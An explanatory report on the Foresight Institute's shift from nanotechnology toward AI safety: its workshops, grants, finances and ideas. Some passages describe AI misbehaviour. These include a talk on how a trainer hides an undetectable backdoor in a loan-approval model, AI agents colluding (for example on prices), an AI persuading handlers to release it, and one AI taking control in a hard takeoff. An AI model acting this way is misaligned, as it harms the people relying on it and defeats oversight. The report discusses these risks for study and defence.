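Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had already linked security to AI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They argued that even an AGI with the right goals would be unreliable if intruders could reprogram it, or if it could exploit flaws in its own software. They also expected attack programs to find unknown flaws on their own, and thought existing computer systems would not survive such attacks. They recommended seL4, among other defences. It is a small operating system core that engineers have mathematically proved secure under certain assumptions about the hardware.

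Miller chaired the 2022 workshop in San Francisco on 4–5 October. Duettmann and King (2022), in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, described its subject as underfunded and little known to specialists in each field. Miller argued that people cooperate through computer systems with terrible security, and that the human effort needed to break into them had so far limited the damage, but that AI was starting to remove that limit. About half of the 18 talks, however, were mainly about cryptography or blockchains, including private currency exchanges and proving where a file is stored.

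AI safety was more prominent when 60 invited researchers, engineers and funders met at the Internet Archive on 10–11 July 2023. In *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023) set out two questions: how cryptography and security can protect cooperation between people, and how to extend that protection to dealings between people and AI systems. Jan Leike described OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that would help make more powerful AI follow human intentions. OpenAI planned to test its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

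Two of the other talks showed more clearly what security research could add. Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford explained how the person who trains a model can hide a back door in it. For example, a bank might buy a model to judge loan applications without knowing that a small secret change to an application guarantees approval. The trainer can disguise the back door among choices that look random, so testing the model on ordinary applications would not reveal it.

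Lewis Hammond, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, spoke about people who delegate tasks to AI systems that then deal with one another. Even if each system obeys its owner, the group could reach a result that is bad for everyone. The systems might also collude, and one of the three winning project proposals was about preventing collusion.

Duettmann also liked the idea of encrypting an entire neural network so that its answers would be unreadable without a key. A thief could not use the network, and its owner could release one answer at a time. The owner would still need another way to judge which answers were safe to release.

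The next workshop, on 14–15 May 2024, returned to the multipolar question. It covered cryptography, security and "multipolar scenarios", according to the title of the Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024). In its invitation, *2024 intelligent cooperation workshop* (2024), the institute still called the overlap between AI and security "nascent but promising".

### Copying a brain to keep AI safe

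In 2023 the institute also held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying the working structure of a brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would. Anders Sandberg, co-author of an early roadmap for the field, chaired it. Duettmann said the institute took up the subject because people expected AGI sooner and because it already had members in both AI and neurotechnology.

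The usual safety argument is that an emulated person would start out with human values, whereas an AI built from scratch might have almost any goals. Emulations might also think fast enough to help people supervise other AI systems. But being human would not be enough to make them safe, because their owners could copy or speed up an ambitious person as easily as a kind one.

Earlier AGI is an awkward reason to turn to brain emulation because it leaves less time to develop a difficult technology that needs detailed brain scans and large computers. Emulation can help only if it, or some useful part of it, arrives before the systems it is meant to make safer. Duettmann's rule is based on how neglected an area is and what the institute's members know, but it doesn't explicitly include whether the work could be finished in time.

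### How well the rule fits the meetings

The institute was early to the subject of AI coordination, but others were also holding meetings on AI. The White House held four workshops in 2016, including one on safety and control, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership write that, two months after the institute's first AGI meeting, the company GoodAI helped organise one in Tokyo on avoiding an AI race.

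The report on the 2018 workshop lists new programmes at Oxford, DeepMind and elsewhere, and gives this growth in the field as a reason to meet, since the groups needed to compare their work. In its December letter, the institute called coordination among AI safety efforts "still neglected" and asked for $30,000 towards more workshops. Coordination could have been neglected even as the field grew, if many groups were studying governance and few were bringing them together. Still, if the institute left the subject because governance work had grown, that reason already applied before the 2019 workshop.

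The other half of the rule fits better. Miller had worked on computer security since the 1980s, and all three AGI reports discuss it. In 2017 participants listed it among the most useful subjects for future meetings. Security was therefore an existing interest by 2022, when the institute dropped most of the diplomacy and kept the part its members knew best.

Money may also have influenced the choice. The 2018 report noted that some people in cryptocurrency could by then give more than traditional funders, and recommended approaching them. The Filecoin Foundation, which supports a blockchain storage network, and Agoric, Miller's company, helped sponsor the 2023 workshop. There is no evidence that the sponsors chose its subject, but Duettmann's explanation does not mention funding.

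Duettmann also said in March 2023 that the institute was considering holding coordination workshops again, because AGI seemed closer and interest had revived. Under her rule, greater interest should count against a subject, though greater urgency could outweigh it. The rule doesn't specify how to weigh the two, so it could justify either resuming the workshops or not.

### Whether the workshops changed anything

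Someone in the same session asked which decisions the institute's work had influenced. Duettmann replied that they were hard to trace, and that most were about founding or funding projects. She said that two people who met at an institute event had started a carbon-removal company that later raised $30 million, and that workshops had helped a university project on simulating molecular machines obtain $15 million. Her closest example to AI safety was a project that uses language models to simulate the preferences of groups. She did not mention any decision by an AI company or a government about how to develop or regulate AI.

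The workshop reports don't contain one either. The 2018 report praised a charter that OpenAI had already published. The most developed proposals in the 2019 report, including a "windfall clause" under which AI companies would promise to share extremely large profits, came from an earlier meeting in Puerto Rico that other organisations were following up. Leike's talk in 2023 described a plan that OpenAI had already adopted, though he invited the audience to look for faults in it.

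The institute could attract the right people. Leike attended the 2019 workshop while he was at DeepMind, and three Anthropic employees came in 2023. According to the December 2018 letter, participants rated the meetings among the top AI safety events in the world, but the letter was a fundraising appeal and the participants were the institute's guests. Some influence may have gone unrecorded, because the 2019 discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids people to reveal who said what.

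The clearest result was a new AI safety grant programme at the institute itself. Duettmann and colleagues announced it in their report on the July 2023 workshop, to support progress on the workshop's subjects until the next meeting.

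## What AI safety work does the institute fund, and how much of its activity is that?

The institute opened its AI safety grants to applicants in August 2023. It had long given prizes and fellowships, but this was its first grant programme, according to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023). By 2024 the grants were its largest programme and made up about 41% of its spending. They did not displace its other work, on which it spent more in 2024 than it had spent in total in 2022. The institute's fastest growth came before it made any grants.

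### Small grants for neglected ideas

At launch the institute offered $1 million to $1.2 million a year for neurotechnology and brain emulation, computer security and cryptography, and multipolar scenarios. It thought other funders were neglecting these areas and that AGI might arrive soon enough to make speed important.

More than 50 applications had arrived by the autumn and more than 80 by the end of the year. In a fundraising post, the Foresight Institute reported that it had made three grants and considered fifteen applicants worth funding, more than its $1 million budget would cover. It later appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, and reported there that it had given $440,000 to ten projects. It had often paid only the lowest amount an applicant asked for, and it believed the ten could have made good use of $2.4 million. It also liked another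 twelve applications but gave them no money.

The Foresight Institute's January 2025 call for proposals, *AI Safety Grant RFP*, favours underexplored approaches that could have a rapid effect and encourages speculative, high-risk projects. Staff read the proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. A funder of high-risk projects should expect many to fail, so a few disappointing ones would not prove that it chose badly.

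In its Manifund appeal, the institute said the whole programme could fail if the projects missed their milestones or if the chosen areas turned out not to matter. The second failure would be much harder to notice, because every grantee could report good results even though the work did little for AI safety.

### Human-like minds before AGI

The neurotechnology grants are meant to help researchers develop software modelled on people before anyone builds an AGI with unknown goals. Whole brain emulation may not arrive in time, so the institute also invited work on "lo-fi" emulations, which imitate a brain's behaviour without copying all of its structure.

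Its example was a laboratory mouse filmed for its entire life. Engineers would train a model on the video to predict what the mouse does next, without data from its brain. The same approach might work for a person, with speech, writing and some brain recordings added to the video.

Lo-fi emulation should be cheaper and faster than full emulation, but it loses some of the safety appeal. A full emulation copies the mechanism that produces the behaviour, so there is more reason to expect it to match the original in unfamiliar conditions. Two systems that behave alike in every recorded situation can still behave differently in a new one. Developers already train chatbots to imitate human writing, for example, but few people would take that as proof that chatbots share human values.

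By late 2024 the Foresight Institute had given this area a blunter title, "Neurotech to integrate with or compete against AGI", in its *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*. "Integrate" refers to brain-computer interfaces, which would let people work with AI more directly. In a 2025 call, the institute also asked for projects that use brain recordings to adjust AI models, and for ways to study artificial neural networks with the methods neuroscientists use on biological ones. These more modest projects could help with existing AI systems even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

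The clearest published result is a report on the state of brain emulation by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and three colleagues, which the institute announced in its November 2025 newsletter, *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. The report assesses how far researchers are from emulating a human brain. The institute's grant criteria, unlike Duettmann's rule for choosing workshop subjects, explicitly consider timing, and favour projects with concrete results within one to three years. Funding the report was therefore sensible, because a survey of the field can easily be finished in that time, while a human brain emulation probably cannot.

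### Security, for and against the AI

Security research could reduce the risk from AI by keeping thieves from stealing a powerful model or altering it to serve them. It could also contain the model itself. The institute asked for systems that limit an AI's access to what its task requires, as Miller and Drexler's scheme did for the untrusted translator.

Cryptography might also help rival developers check on one another. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model will help people make weapons. The developer won't hand over the model, and the inspector won't reveal the test questions because the developer could train the model to pass. With suitable cryptographic methods, they could run the test together and learn only the score. This addresses the monitoring problem that troubled participants in the institute's early workshops, though the inspector would still need proof that the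 tested model is the one the developer uses.

In 2025 the institute began funding AI tools that search software for flaws, and tools that write mathematical proofs that a program behaves as specified. Flaw-finding tools are as useful to attackers as to defenders, so they improve security only if defenders run them first and install the repairs quickly. Proofs favor defenders more because they can rule out a whole class of flaws in advance, but a proof holds only if its assumptions are true.

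Past grantees include Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, whose group developed the seL4 operating system core that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had recommended. The institute also lists Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Dawn Song of the University of California. Its lists give names and institutions but not grant amounts or findings, so they show that the institute can attract well-known researchers but reveal little about what the grants achieved.

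### Teaching networks to cooperate

Keenan Pepper received one of the first two grants, $70,000 for computing and a researcher to study "embedded agents" in virtual worlds. The main aim was to reproduce the results of the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* with trained neural networks.

Hall's example of two cheating neighbours is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two players might each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so two self-interested players both defect.

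The outcome can change if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program can be written to cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A program that always defects cannot exploit them, because they will never find a proof that it cooperates.

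The original programs were short formulas that people wrote by hand. Pepper wanted to know whether transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, could learn to do the same. A transformer would normally have to predict its opponent's behaviour instead of proving it, and could be wrong. If it mistakes a defector for a cooperator with probability *p*, the defector earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. An honest cooperator that the network always recognises earns 2, so a defector earns more than the cooperator if it fools the network more than half the time. The project was worth trying because powerful AI systems are far more likely to be trained networks than hand-written formulas.

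The other early grant, of $52,682, went to Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö. They were building Aintelope to study how values form. In this framework, several agents with a model of human emotions cooperate.

By 2025 the institute wanted agents that negotiate on people's behalf and find "Pareto-preferred" deals, which leave nobody worse off and at least one party better off. Whether a deal qualifies depends on who counts as a party. If two shops' pricing agents agree to charge more, both shops gain at their customers' expense. The institute also funds work on preventing collusion between AI systems, so it recognises the danger, but researchers will need to show how an agent can be good at striking deals and still refuse collusive ones.

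### Automating the research

In late 2024 the institute added a fourth area, automated research and forecasting. It reasoned that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI, so safety research will fall behind unless AI speeds up that research too. In its 2025 call, the institute asked for open-source agents that can read papers, generate hypotheses, and design and run experiments in any field.

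This is the hardest of the four areas to defend as safety work. An agent that can adapt to any field can also be used to make AI more powerful. If such tools doubled the pace of all research, safety researchers would be twice as productive but no closer to catching up with the work on making AI more powerful. The institute's case is stronger for tools specific to safety, or for problems where safety researchers lack the staff of large companies.

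Forecasting has a clearer benefit, since governments and developers can prepare better if they know roughly when AI systems will gain dangerous abilities. Past grantees include Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Adam Binksmith of AI Digest.

### Offices and computers as well as money

In November 2025 the Foresight Institute announced that it would tie its grants to two "nodes", one in San Francisco and one in Berlin. Its *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* presents them as a celebration of the institute's 40th anniversary. Each node offers free office space, events and computing to teams that use AI as their main tool. People can also apply for a desk or for computing without a grant, but the institute now gives money alone only in exceptional cases.

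The nodes cover seven areas. Five of them (security, private AI, cooperative AI, science and forecasting, and neurotechnology) continue the earlier grants in some form, and the other two are longevity and molecular nanotechnology. In mid-2026, the institute offered about $3 million a year in grants of $10,000 to $100,000 on its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* page. It waived its AI safety criteria for longevity and nanotechnology, so part of the $3 million was not for AI safety even by its own standards.

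The nodes are a response to the concentration of computing, talent and decisions in a few companies. Researchers who own their computers can keep their data private, and no company can cut off their access. However, a $100,000 grant buys very little computing by the standards of the leading AI companies, so the nodes can make small teams more independent but can hardly reduce that concentration.

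If privately owned computing became powerful and common, it would create a different problem, because nobody could easily see who was using it to do something dangerous. In the latest version of *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the institute warns of both "civilization-destroying capabilities" and centralised power. Spreading computing more widely counters the centralisation of power but may increase the danger from destructive capabilities.

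That version is a call for proposals with a deadline of 31 October 2026, and it adds an affiliated node in Cape Town, run with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. The call has three parts:

- Local compute, for machines that individuals or communities own and control.
- Coordination and accountability, which includes AI insurance and independent institutions that can assess AI risk.
- AI-first science, in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology.

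Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000. The institute previously preferred open-source projects and now requires grantees to publish their code, data and other results. The requirement has no explicit exception for security work, although a tool that finds flaws in software may be safer if kept private for a while.

### Money advertised and money paid

The institute's advertised budget rose quickly and then fell. In its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), it promised $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with grants from $10,000 to more than $300,000. The plan for the nodes cut the yearly total by at least a third, though the offices and computing also have value for grantees.

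| Period | Advertised per year | Known payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch, August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | $440,000 to the first ten projects |
| Late 2024 | $1.5–2 million | $1,468,345 in grants of all kinds during 2024 |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | No filing yet |
| Mid-2026 | About $3 million | No filing yet |

The 2024 figure comes from the institute's tax filing, a Form 990, which it links from its *About* page. The institute paid roughly what it had said it would that year, which was more than it promised at launch and slightly below the range it was advertising by December.

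The 2025 figure is more doubtful. In its call that spring, the institute said it planned to "continue to fund ~$5M in grants annually", although it had paid less than a third of that in 2024. According to the Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), it began 2025 with $1,424,369 reserved for AI safety. To pay out even $4.5 million, it would have had to raise about $3 million more during the year or draw heavily on its other funds. That is possible for an organisation whose income was growing so fast, but the 2025 filing, which would show how much it paid, has not yet appeared.

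The 2024 filing names eleven American organisations that received grants:

| Recipient | Grant |
| --- | --- |
| Empiriqal | $145,419 |
| FAR AI | $107,110 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 |
| MATS Research | $70,000 |
| Ashgro | $59,200 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 |
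| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 |

Several of these are established AI safety groups. FAR AI does technical research, Convergence Analysis studies how AI might develop and how to govern it, and MATS trains new researchers. Such grants are slightly at odds with the aim of backing neglected and speculative ideas, although an established group can run an unusual project. The filing lists nearly all the payments only as research grants.

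The eleven grants add up to $778,845. Another $596,000 went abroad and $93,500 went to individuals in the United States. The filing does not name those recipients, who received 47% of the grant money. The last two organisations in the table received money for "general purpose" rather than research, so about 2% of the $1,468,345 total probably had nothing to do with AI safety.

### Two-fifths of the spending

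The auditors put the cost of the AI safety programme at $1,521,588 out of total spending of $3,749,518, which is the 41% given above. That share excludes any events about AI and the salaries of employees who run the programme, which the accounts do not divide by subject.

One way to allow for this is to exclude salaries and overheads and count only the direct costs of the institute's programmes. AI safety accounted for 58% of those. Its true share of the whole is probably between the two figures, because programmes don't all need staff and overheads in proportion to their direct costs. Grants move a lot of money with little labour, while conferences need many hours of work.

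AI was the institute's largest expense by far in 2024, but it made up a much smaller share of its activities. The 2024 filing describes year-long strategy groups, two large events, four technical workshops, prizes, and a fellowship for more than 40 people. These covered molecular machines, longevity, neurotechnology, space, and computing, a category that included both AI and cybersecurity.

In 2024 the events earned back $580,641 of the $610,730 they cost, so the institute could keep up a broad programme of meetings while its donors paid for grants in one field.

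AI safety's share of spending may have grown further since then. If the institute did pay $4.5 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and spent the same as before on everything else, those grants would have made up about two-thirds of its spending. The nodes then made this share harder to calculate. A team that uses AI to design molecular machines in the Berlin office is doing nanotechnology on a grant from an AI programme, and there is no obviously right way to classify its work.

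### Growth that began before the grants

It would be easy to assume that AI safety money turned a tiny organisation into a much larger one. The yearly figures from ProPublica fit that story only in part:

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | $136,880 | $131,233 |
| 2015 | $173,114 | $255,901 |
| 2020 | $501,957 | $402,505 |
| 2021 | $1,599,886 | $1,048,841 |
| 2022 | $2,404,522 | $1,966,829 |
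| 2023 | $3,557,013 | $2,623,084 |
| 2024 | $9,356,634 | $3,749,519 |

The institute's revenue nearly quintupled between 2020 and 2022, before it had an AI grant programme, and nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. Spending, which is a better measure of activity, also nearly quintupled in the first two years but only nearly doubled in the next two.

Almost all the income in 2021 and 2022 came from donations, and the filings do not show why donors gave. The institute may have benefited from Duettmann becoming president in 2020, or from the supporters it already had in cryptocurrency, whose prices were very high in 2021. The AI safety grants could not have caused the early growth, though the institute's existing interest in AI might have appealed to the same donors.

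The institute added its AI safety grant programme without cutting back its older work. It spent about $2.23 million outside the programme in 2024, 13% more than its entire budget in 2022, though inflation accounts for some of that increase.

### Who pays

Much of the jump in revenue in 2024 came from a single noncash donation, which the filing values at $4,486,088, or 48% of the year's revenue. The auditors value it at $4,491,357 and describe it as cryptocurrency that the donor had restricted to AI safety and an endowment. Neither the filing nor the audit names the donor, and American charities may leave donors' names out of the public copies of their filings. Without the gift, revenue would still have grown by more than a third over 2023.

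At the end of 2024 the institute held $4,214,866 that donors had restricted to particular purposes. Almost half of it, $2,027,648, was an endowment for whole brain emulation, which probably included part of the cryptocurrency gift. That endowment and the money reserved for AI safety together made up 82% of the restricted funds. Because an endowment is meant to last, the institute is likely to keep brain emulation on its programme even if its staff lose interest in it.

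The AI safety grants began with a recurring donation of about $1 million a year, also from a donor the institute did not name in its Manifund appeal. The institute credits Protocol Labs, Gigafund, 100 Plus Capital and private donors with supporting the nodes.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended two grants to the Foresight Institute in 2023. Neither was for the AI safety programme, although the donor's *2023 Grants* page lists the Foresight Institute among groups that mostly work on AI safety. In July it recommended $1 million for Existential Hope, a project that promotes positive visions of the future, according to its grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2023). In October it recommended another $290,000 for the same project and for "technology trees", which map the obstacles to progress in a field. The *2023 Grants* page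 describes only the October grant, so the July one may belong to an earlier round.

The institute's donors, directors and grantees overlap somewhat. Its board includes Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital and Dean Tribble of Agoric, and its past grantees include Mark Miller, also of Agoric. The institute requires directors to disclose their interests, and it reported no grants to related persons in 2024. Such ties are common in small fields, but they are a good reason to publish what each grant paid for.

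In 2024 the institute used $3,310,257 that donors had earmarked for specific purposes, equal to 88% of its spending. So the rise of AI safety in its accounts reflects what donors wanted to fund as well as what its staff thought important.

### What remains of nanotechnology

Duettmann wrote in March 2023 that most of the institute's fellowships, prizes, workshops and seminars were still in molecular nanotechnology. The institute's progress report from that autumn does not support this. One of the five monthly seminar groups was on nanotechnology, and only two of the ten talks the institute highlighted were about molecular machines. Fellowships were spread over the same five fields. The prizes also rewarded work on longevity, computer security and student rockets. Her statement may have been truer of the institute's history than of its programme that year, or she may have meant that nanotechnology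 still got more attention than any other single subject.

Nanotechnology remained part of the institute's work. The September 2023 workshop on molecular systems drew 60 researchers, as many as the AI and security workshop in July. Its purpose was to advance the "original vision of nanotechnology", tools that people can reprogram to make chosen chemical bonds in large numbers. In October 2024 the institute held another workshop, on designing working nanomachines. The day before, it hosted the launch of a molecular engineering platform with Eric Drexler, according to Duettmann's Foresight Institute profile. Drexler was evidently willing to appear at the institute's events, though he may no longer be associated with it.

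The Feynman Prizes also continue, and received 37 applications in 2023. The institute has sometimes used them to recognize important work early. Fraser Stoddart won one nine years before he shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. The award was only $5,000 in 2023, and the institute hoped to raise it to $20,000. Its awards in all fields cost $32,520 in 2024, and it paid out 45 times as much in grants. But donors have set aside $421,984 for the prizes, enough to cover awards on the 2024 scale for about 13 years.

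The accounts do not show how much the institute spends on nanotechnology. As a rough guess, if nanotechnology took a fifth of the money for awards, events and other programme expenses in 2024, that would be about $145,000, less than a tenth of the cost of the AI safety programme. By this measure, nanotechnology is now a minor subject at an organisation founded to promote it, though it still regularly features in the institute's meetings, prizes and fellowships.

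The nodes have slightly improved nanotechnology's position by offering project grants for it, not just prizes. Past grantees include Brent James Fielden of the Biomolecular Nanotechnology Lab. Dean Thomas, who works in Lee Cronin's chemistry group at Glasgow, has been both a fellow and a grantee. He wants chemists to be able to submit a digital design and have an automated laboratory run the experiment.

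The terms have also become more favourable to nanotechnology. In mid-2026 the institute said nanotechnology and longevity projects would get smaller grants than AI safety projects. In the autumn call, the smaller grants are for human empowerment and for AI insurance and open governance, while "automated nanotechnology" is among the areas eligible for larger ones. However, the autumn call does not repeat the waiver of the safety criteria. The institute may simply have left it out by mistake, but if it enforces the criteria as written, a team designing molecular machines will have to explain how its work would reduce the existential risk from AI.

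### Peterson's return

The Foresight Institute's staff page still listed Allison Duettmann as chief executive in June 2026. In October she left that post to join the board, and Christine Peterson moved from the board to become interim president.

Peterson's return as interim president does not seem to mean that the institute is going back to nanotechnology. She helped found it to prepare for nanotechnology, but according to her profile, Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson*, she also lectures and writes about AI and longevity and advises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She also co-wrote the institute's work on security and AI. An interim president usually keeps an organisation running while the board looks for a successor, and the institute has not announced a new direction. It describes its mission in the same words as in the 2024 filing.

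Its job advertisements also suggest continuity. The institute is looking for programme managers for computing and community, both central to the nodes, and for someone to manage finance and compliance. Applications for the autumn grants closed in the month that Duettmann stepped down. Reviews take about three months, so the institute should choose the recipients around the end of January 2027. Those will be the first grants from a full call since the change of president.

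## Which ideas carried over from nanotechnology to AI?

An idea carried over from nanotechnology to AI if the same people or texts link its two uses. The best evidence is a text that applies the idea to both technologies. One person holding similar ideas about both is weaker evidence, because that person may have reached them separately. Replicators and AI systems resemble each other in several ways, but a resemblance with neither kind of link is only an analogy.

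In *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system*, Nouri (2025) called for AI that can fight back against malicious uses of AI. The 2006 guidelines also used the term "immune system", but there is no known connection between the two proposals, and biology is an obvious source for such a comparison.

Some of the institute's ideas about AI did not come from nanotechnology. Drexler wrote about replicators and thinking machines in the same book, and Miller was working on computer security a decade before he helped draft the guidelines.

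### Growth that feeds on itself

The concern about self-replication carried over from nanotechnology to AI. A replicator is dangerous because it makes more replicators, and AI could grow in a similar way if each system helped to build a better one. The announcement for the institute's 2010 conference explicitly linked the two by grouping nanofactories and self-improving AIs as "autogenous" systems.

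The guidelines' remedy, blocking or capping a replicator's growth, did not carry over to AI. In their 2017 paper, Peterson and colleagues accepted that a "hard takeoff", in which one AI suddenly takes control, was more likely than a gradual rise and more dangerous, but they did not propose to limit self-improvement. They argued that if people can give the first such AI a good goal, they can also stop it from taking over, and should instead spread its abilities among many owners.

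That inference is doubtful. The designers of one AI might be able to give it a good goal on their own, but spreading the technology safely also depends on what all the other owners do with it.

The same paper also discusses a second kind of copying, the spread of knowledge. Peterson and her co-authors expected knowledge of how to build AGI to spread so quickly that confining the first AGI would not be enough, so they wanted everyone else's computers to be secure before that knowledge spread. Joy had worried about the same kind of knowledge, but he wanted people to stop before they had it.

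Since late 2024, the institute has also cited self-feeding growth as a reason to fund automated safety research. None of its published grant areas is about restricting how AI systems improve themselves.

### Many bounded tasks instead of one agent

To prevent runaway replicators, Drexler proposed a factory full of machines that could not copy themselves. His main proposal for AI, "comprehensive AI services", has a similar structure. He presented it at OpenAI and DeepMind before explaining it at a London conference in 2018.

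In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had been mistaken when they first imagined advanced AI as a single agent that acts in the world to achieve its goals. He traced this picture to an idealised model of human decision makers, which researchers used because they had no advanced AI to study.

He preferred to start from how developers make AI systems and what the systems do. The systems mostly perform tasks, such as translating a text or recognising a face, with limited time and resources. Research and development also consists of tasks, which developers can automate one by one. AI would then improve faster and faster without any individual system trying to make itself more powerful.

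The services become "comprehensive" when they include developing new services. A customer who needs something no existing system can do could order a new system that does it. In Drexler's view, this provides the generality that people expect from AGI without requiring a general-purpose agent.

He supported the proposal by distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. In principle, the expert could stop learning and still solve them. Similarly, developers can train a system and then use it without further training.

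Drexler's best example is a translation system that knows more than any person about history, chemistry and human motives. It would need that knowledge to translate well, but it would do nothing except translate. He considered such a system superintelligent but not an agent.

He did not want to abolish agents. A self-driving car, for example, has to plan and act, but only to complete a journey. For decisions with larger effects, he expected AI services to offer people a choice of plans. He deliberately chose war as a hard example. A commander might ask for plans that balance military effect, civilian deaths and foreign opinion differently, and another service could predict which plans people would object to.

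AI as a technology could improve itself without any single AI doing so, much as a nanofactory could multiply even though none of its machines could copy itself.

The evidence that one idea led to the other is weaker. Drexler is behind both, but he did not compare them in his talk. He mentioned nanotechnology mainly to joke that it had once been respectable when advanced AI was not, and that the two had since changed places. He traced his ideas on AI safety to conversations around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher who chaired his doctoral committee, about 14 years before the nanofactory paper. Drexler probably applied the same way of thinking to both problems, rather than basing his AI safety ideas on the paper.

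### Would agents win anyway?

An audience member asked whether a system that could learn and do everything would be more useful, and so more competitive, than separate services. Drexler replied that nobody could train it sensibly. He saw no single measure of success that would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and a tennis-playing robot, so he thought of them as separate tasks.

Large language models have weakened this reply. A model trained only to predict text can, with enough training text, answer questions about both chemistry and Greek. Developers can then build the same model into an agent.

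Speed is another reason to prefer agents. Suppose an AI service takes a minute to plan and carry out a step, and a human takes an hour to approve it. An agent that needs no approval could finish 61 steps in the time the supervised service takes to finish one. Drexler expected leaders to keep the important choices for themselves, because they would not want to give up power and because strategy unfolds slowly. That is plausible for a head of government, but less so for a company whose competitors respond within seconds.

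The comparison with the nanofactory also fails because AI services need much less added to them to become an agent than a machine from a nanofactory needs to copy itself. A machine taken out of a nanofactory is inert because it physically lacks most of what it would need to do so. A programmer could turn AI services into an agent, even if none of them were agents individually, by writing a short loop that gets the next step from a planning service, has other services carry it out, and sends the result back to the planner.

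Drexler worried more about the people who would use AI than about an AI seizing power. He named arms races, propaganda and attacks on computer networks as ways AI could make the world unstable. With nanotechnology, too, he had come to worry less about runaway machines than about military competition.

In these years he also worked on how to make rivals want the same future. He thought advanced AI and manufacturing could produce so much that nearly everyone would be far better off. Billionaires might compete to build starships, while families in rural Africa could afford trips into orbit. He used these extravagant examples to argue that groups with plenty to gain have less reason to fight. He called this approach "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and it became important to the institute.

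### What a broadcast signal would be in software

A replicator that receives its instructions by broadcast stops copying itself when it loses the signal. The nearest equivalent in software is an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers and answers users' requests over the internet. If the developer closes the connection, users lose access to the model because they have no copy of it.

Users never held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The weights correspond to the replicator's blueprint, and the safeguard works only while the weights stay on the servers.

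A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in 800 seconds, slightly less than the 1,000 seconds Drexler's imaginary replicator needed to copy itself by placing a billion atoms. The thief would need only a disk. The original would stay in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Closing the connection afterwards would cut off honest users without affecting the thief.

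The guidelines' other main safeguard, the artificial "vitamin", has an even weaker counterpart in AI, the advanced chips needed to run a large model. These chips are scarce enough that governments restrict their export. Each new replicator uses up some of the vitamin, so the supply limits how many can ever be built. Copying a model uses up no chips, so a shortage limits only how many copies can run at once. People can still store a copy until they have the chips to run it.

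Encrypting the model, an idea Duettmann liked in 2023, could restore some of the protection, since a stolen copy without its key would be like a replicator out of range of its signal. *Gaming the Future*, the institute's book on cooperation, describes related methods for computing on encrypted data, but its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, says they are too expensive to use on a large scale for now.

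Encryption does not remove one further difference. Unlike a replicator, which cannot argue with the person who controls the signal, an AI might persuade its handlers to let it out, as Bostrom had warned. Peterson and colleagues could not rule this out but did not find it plausible that people would be so gullible. They suggested experiments on earlier systems to test this.

Nobody at the institute seems to have compared broadcast replicators with AI models on a server, so by the test the comparison is only an analogy. It is also not very reassuring.

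### From the immune system to computer security

The idea of defence by many parties has the best-documented history, from Drexler's "active shield" of 1986 to the immune system in version 6 of the guidelines. Jacobstein thought dealing with people who abuse replicators would be much like dealing with people who write internet viruses, so the idea already drew partly on computing before the institute applied it to AI.

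In 2017 Peterson and colleagues cited Drexler's book for the idea of an active shield and discussed nanotechnology and AGI side by side. They reasoned that advanced nanotechnology could do anything a biological weapon could, so a world safe from nanotechnology would also be safe from biological weapons. Likewise, a world safe from AGI would be safe from ordinary hackers. This gave them a reason to start with computer security, since the work would be useful immediately and would also prepare for worse threats.

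Jacobstein expected attackers and defenders of the natural world to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. But if engineers prove mathematically that a computer program can't be broken into, the proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions about the hardware are true.

The authors thought the main obstacle was getting people to use secure systems. Most of the techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but trillions of dollars' worth of software already ran on insecure foundations. They estimated that companies were very unlikely to adopt a security mechanism that cost even 3% more. They recommended growing secure systems inside existing ones until the old systems became unnecessary, as cities strengthen buildings against earthquakes during other renovations instead of demolishing them all.

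The institute presents this paper as a development of its original purpose. Its post *Cyber nano AGI risks computer security effective altruism*, which introduces an interview with Peterson, describes it as both a look at the institute's beginnings and a discussion of how its founding interests evolved.

### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller developed the paper into a Foresight Institute book, *Gaming the Future*, in 2022. It covers how civilisation can cooperate and defend itself better, and how it can do both once AI systems take part.

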